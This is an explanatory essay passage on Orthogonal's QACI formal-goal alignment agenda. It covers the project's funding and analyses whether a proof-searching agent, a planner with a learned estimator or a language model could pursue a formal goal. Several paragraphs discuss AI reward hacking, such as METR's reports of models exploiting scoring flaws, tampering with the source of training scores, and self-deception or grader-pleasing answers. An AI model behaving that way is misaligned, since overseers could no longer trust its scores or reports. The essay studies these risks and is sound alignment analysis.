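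Another commenter asked what would prevent a catastrophic mistake while the AI was confident enough to act but not yet intelligent enough to understand its goal. The defender thought such mistakes were mostly a human problem, because people evolved to believe their own lies in order to lie better, and an AI with no reason to deceive itself would be more rational. The defender was only 60 per cent confident of this and would not have risked the universe on it. The commenter pointed out that developers already penalize models for saying things the developers don't like and may later penalize them for their thoughts, which could give an AI a reason to deceive itself.

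### What became of the work

When Leake announced Orthogonal, several researchers intended to work there full time, and Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Orthogonal was due to receive $713,000 in the second half of 2023, made up of $438,000 from the Lightspeed Grants programme and a $275,000 advance grant. Other researchers showed less interest, and one reader of *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization* regretted how few people had commented on the agenda.

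Orthogonal's published work defines a goal in detail but represents the program that should pursue it only by a symbol. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* does have a heading for posts on how a formally aligned AI would run over time. But in the 2024 discussion, QACI's defender had no idea how Leake planned to train the AI, and guessed only that the method would resemble reinforcement learning more than learning from labelled examples. The public record may understate what Orthogonal achieved, because Leake removed some posts from public listings out of concern that people were careless with hazardous information.

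### An agent that searches for proofs

To test whether the definition U is a system's goal, we can imagine replacing U with 1 − U, which gives low scores to whatever U scored highly. If U is the goal, the system's choices should reverse.

An agent that looks for proofs comes closest to passing this test. Its code contains a list of actions and the text of a definition, which controls its behaviour without any training. For each action, the agent spends a fixed time looking for proofs that the score is at least some number, then takes the action with the highest proven score. In the button example, it could prove that fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below N are prime, so it would press the left button for a score of 1 instead of the right one for 0.6. After the reversal, the left button scores 0 and the right one 0.4, so the agent presses right.

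This control disappears when the agent finds no proof. If the left button scores 1 when the number of primes is odd, the agent can prove only that pressing it scores at least 0. It presses the right button both before and after the reversal, even though the left button has the higher expected score afterward, because its choice depends on the rule for unproved scores. Under that rule, the agent would choose a plan that provably scores 0.01 over one that is almost certain to score 0.9. Since the agent could prove very little about U, its designers would determine most of its actions by choosing this rule.

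The search is also too large to do by brute force. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 10^1806 texts of 1,000 characters. A practical agent would have a trained model suggest proofs and a simple program check them. This is fairly safe, because a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

AI systems can already prove new theorems, sometimes in a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians often prove facts about quantities that nobody can calculate, so this ability is evidence that an AI could learn something about a value definition without evaluating it.

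An AI's ability to prove theorems about the definition is not evidence that it would adopt the definition as a goal. A model that proves a theorem about primes doesn't then try to create more primes. It works on the theorem because somebody asked it to and because its training rewarded good proofs. The facts that matter most for U are also unlike ordinary theorems. No axiom states that the volunteer dislikes cruelty, and a proof of it would have to start from terabytes of brain recordings. The agent could more easily prove conditional statements, such as "if H keeps its present aversion to cruelty, this plan scores below 0.1". It would then need a probability for the condition, and whatever part of the agent supplied that probability would determine much of what the agent did.

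### A planner with a learned estimator

Most developers would rather train a neural network to estimate U and have a planner choose the action with the highest estimate. This system has a goal slot, since its code explicitly searches for actions with high estimates, but the slot contains the network instead of U.

In ordinary training, the network gives an action an estimate V(a), the developers supply the correct value y, and a training step changes the network so as to reduce

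(V(a) − y)².

If V(a) is 0.7, the step raises the estimate when y is 0.9 and lowers it when y is 0.4. When y is U, nobody can supply it, so the developers don't even know which way to adjust the network. Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid this problem, because it needs a reward that someone can calculate after the agent has acted.

The developers would therefore use a substitute for y, such as the opinions of volunteers who had thought about each plan for a day. With enough data, the network learns to predict those opinions. If volunteers give a plan 0.8 after a day and the person in T would give it 0.3 after a thousand years, the network learns 0.8, and more volunteers would only make that estimate more precise. The developers would get the same network if they replaced U with 1 − U or deleted the definition before training began.

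Training the network to be consistent can't replace labels, because consistency doesn't determine whether a good future should score high or low. Developers could, for example, penalize the network if its estimate after an hour of computation is predictably higher or lower than its estimate after a minute. But any set of estimates that passes this test still passes if we subtract every estimate from 1, and a network that always answers 0.5 passes too.

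A better version of the network would take the definition as an input along with the action. The developers could train it on many small definitions that a computer can evaluate, including reversed ones, and on theorems that an AI mathematician had proved about larger definitions. The network could then learn that replacing U with 1 − U reverses which choice is better. Its estimates for the real definition would still depend on how well it extrapolated from brief calculations to a person thinking for centuries, and the developers couldn't measure that.

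Training on a substitute also brings back the danger of tampering, which the definition was supposed to remove. An agent can't tamper with U, which is a fixed number, but it may be able to tamper with whatever produces its training scores. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has reported that frontier models sometimes get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

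A planner trained on ratings of its plans might likewise exploit its raters' mistakes, so METR's findings are a warning about the training that would have to be used in place of U. The findings don't establish that a high score was the models' ultimate goal, and they don't test a formal goal, since nobody had given the models one.

### A language model that reads the definition

A language model is the easiest system to give a definition to, because a developer can put the formula in its instructions and ask it to maximize U. The formula becomes part of the model's input, and the model's earlier training determines how it uses the formula. A terabyte of recordings is far more than a model can read at once, so it would get a description of them. It would probably infer that U measures what a certain volunteer would approve of after long reflection, and would plan accordingly.

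If the developer replaced U with 1 − U, the model might refuse to work against the volunteer's considered wishes, or treat the minus sign as a misprint. Either response could be welcome, but it would mean the model's training had overruled the formula. The model would also have to fill gaps, such as the missing rules for EvalMath in QACI, using its own judgment. In practice it might behave much as if the developer had left out the mathematics and written "do what this person would want on reflection".

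This interpretation could even be better for people than the definition. If the shortest program that fits the recordings describes a hostile civilization, U represents that civilization's wishes. A model that thought the formula was about the volunteer would keep serving the volunteer, and so would not be pursuing U. However, Leake wanted formal goals because human concepts can change their meaning as an AI learns. In a discussion under Soares's post, one participant imagined an AI that wants water and discovers that water can contain either of two kinds of hydrogen. After reflection, it might make only one kind of water, or divide its resources 90 to 10 between them. A model's idea of "what the volunteer would want" could split in a similar way, and the formula would help only if the model went back to it and followed it literally.

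Developers could train the model to pursue the definition in its instructions by rewarding actions that serve it. Somebody would have to decide which actions those were, and for U they would rely on their own guesses about what the formula implies.

Fixed code could retain more control over the agent's choices. It would hold the definition, query the model for the probability that U exceeds various levels under each action, and choose the action with the highest expected U. If the goal were switched to 1 − U, the code would choose the action with the lowest expected U, as long as the model kept giving the same answers about U. The model would only need to report its actual estimates of U, not pursue a high U itself. But nobody can check those reports against U, so training might produce a model that gives whatever answers its graders find believable.
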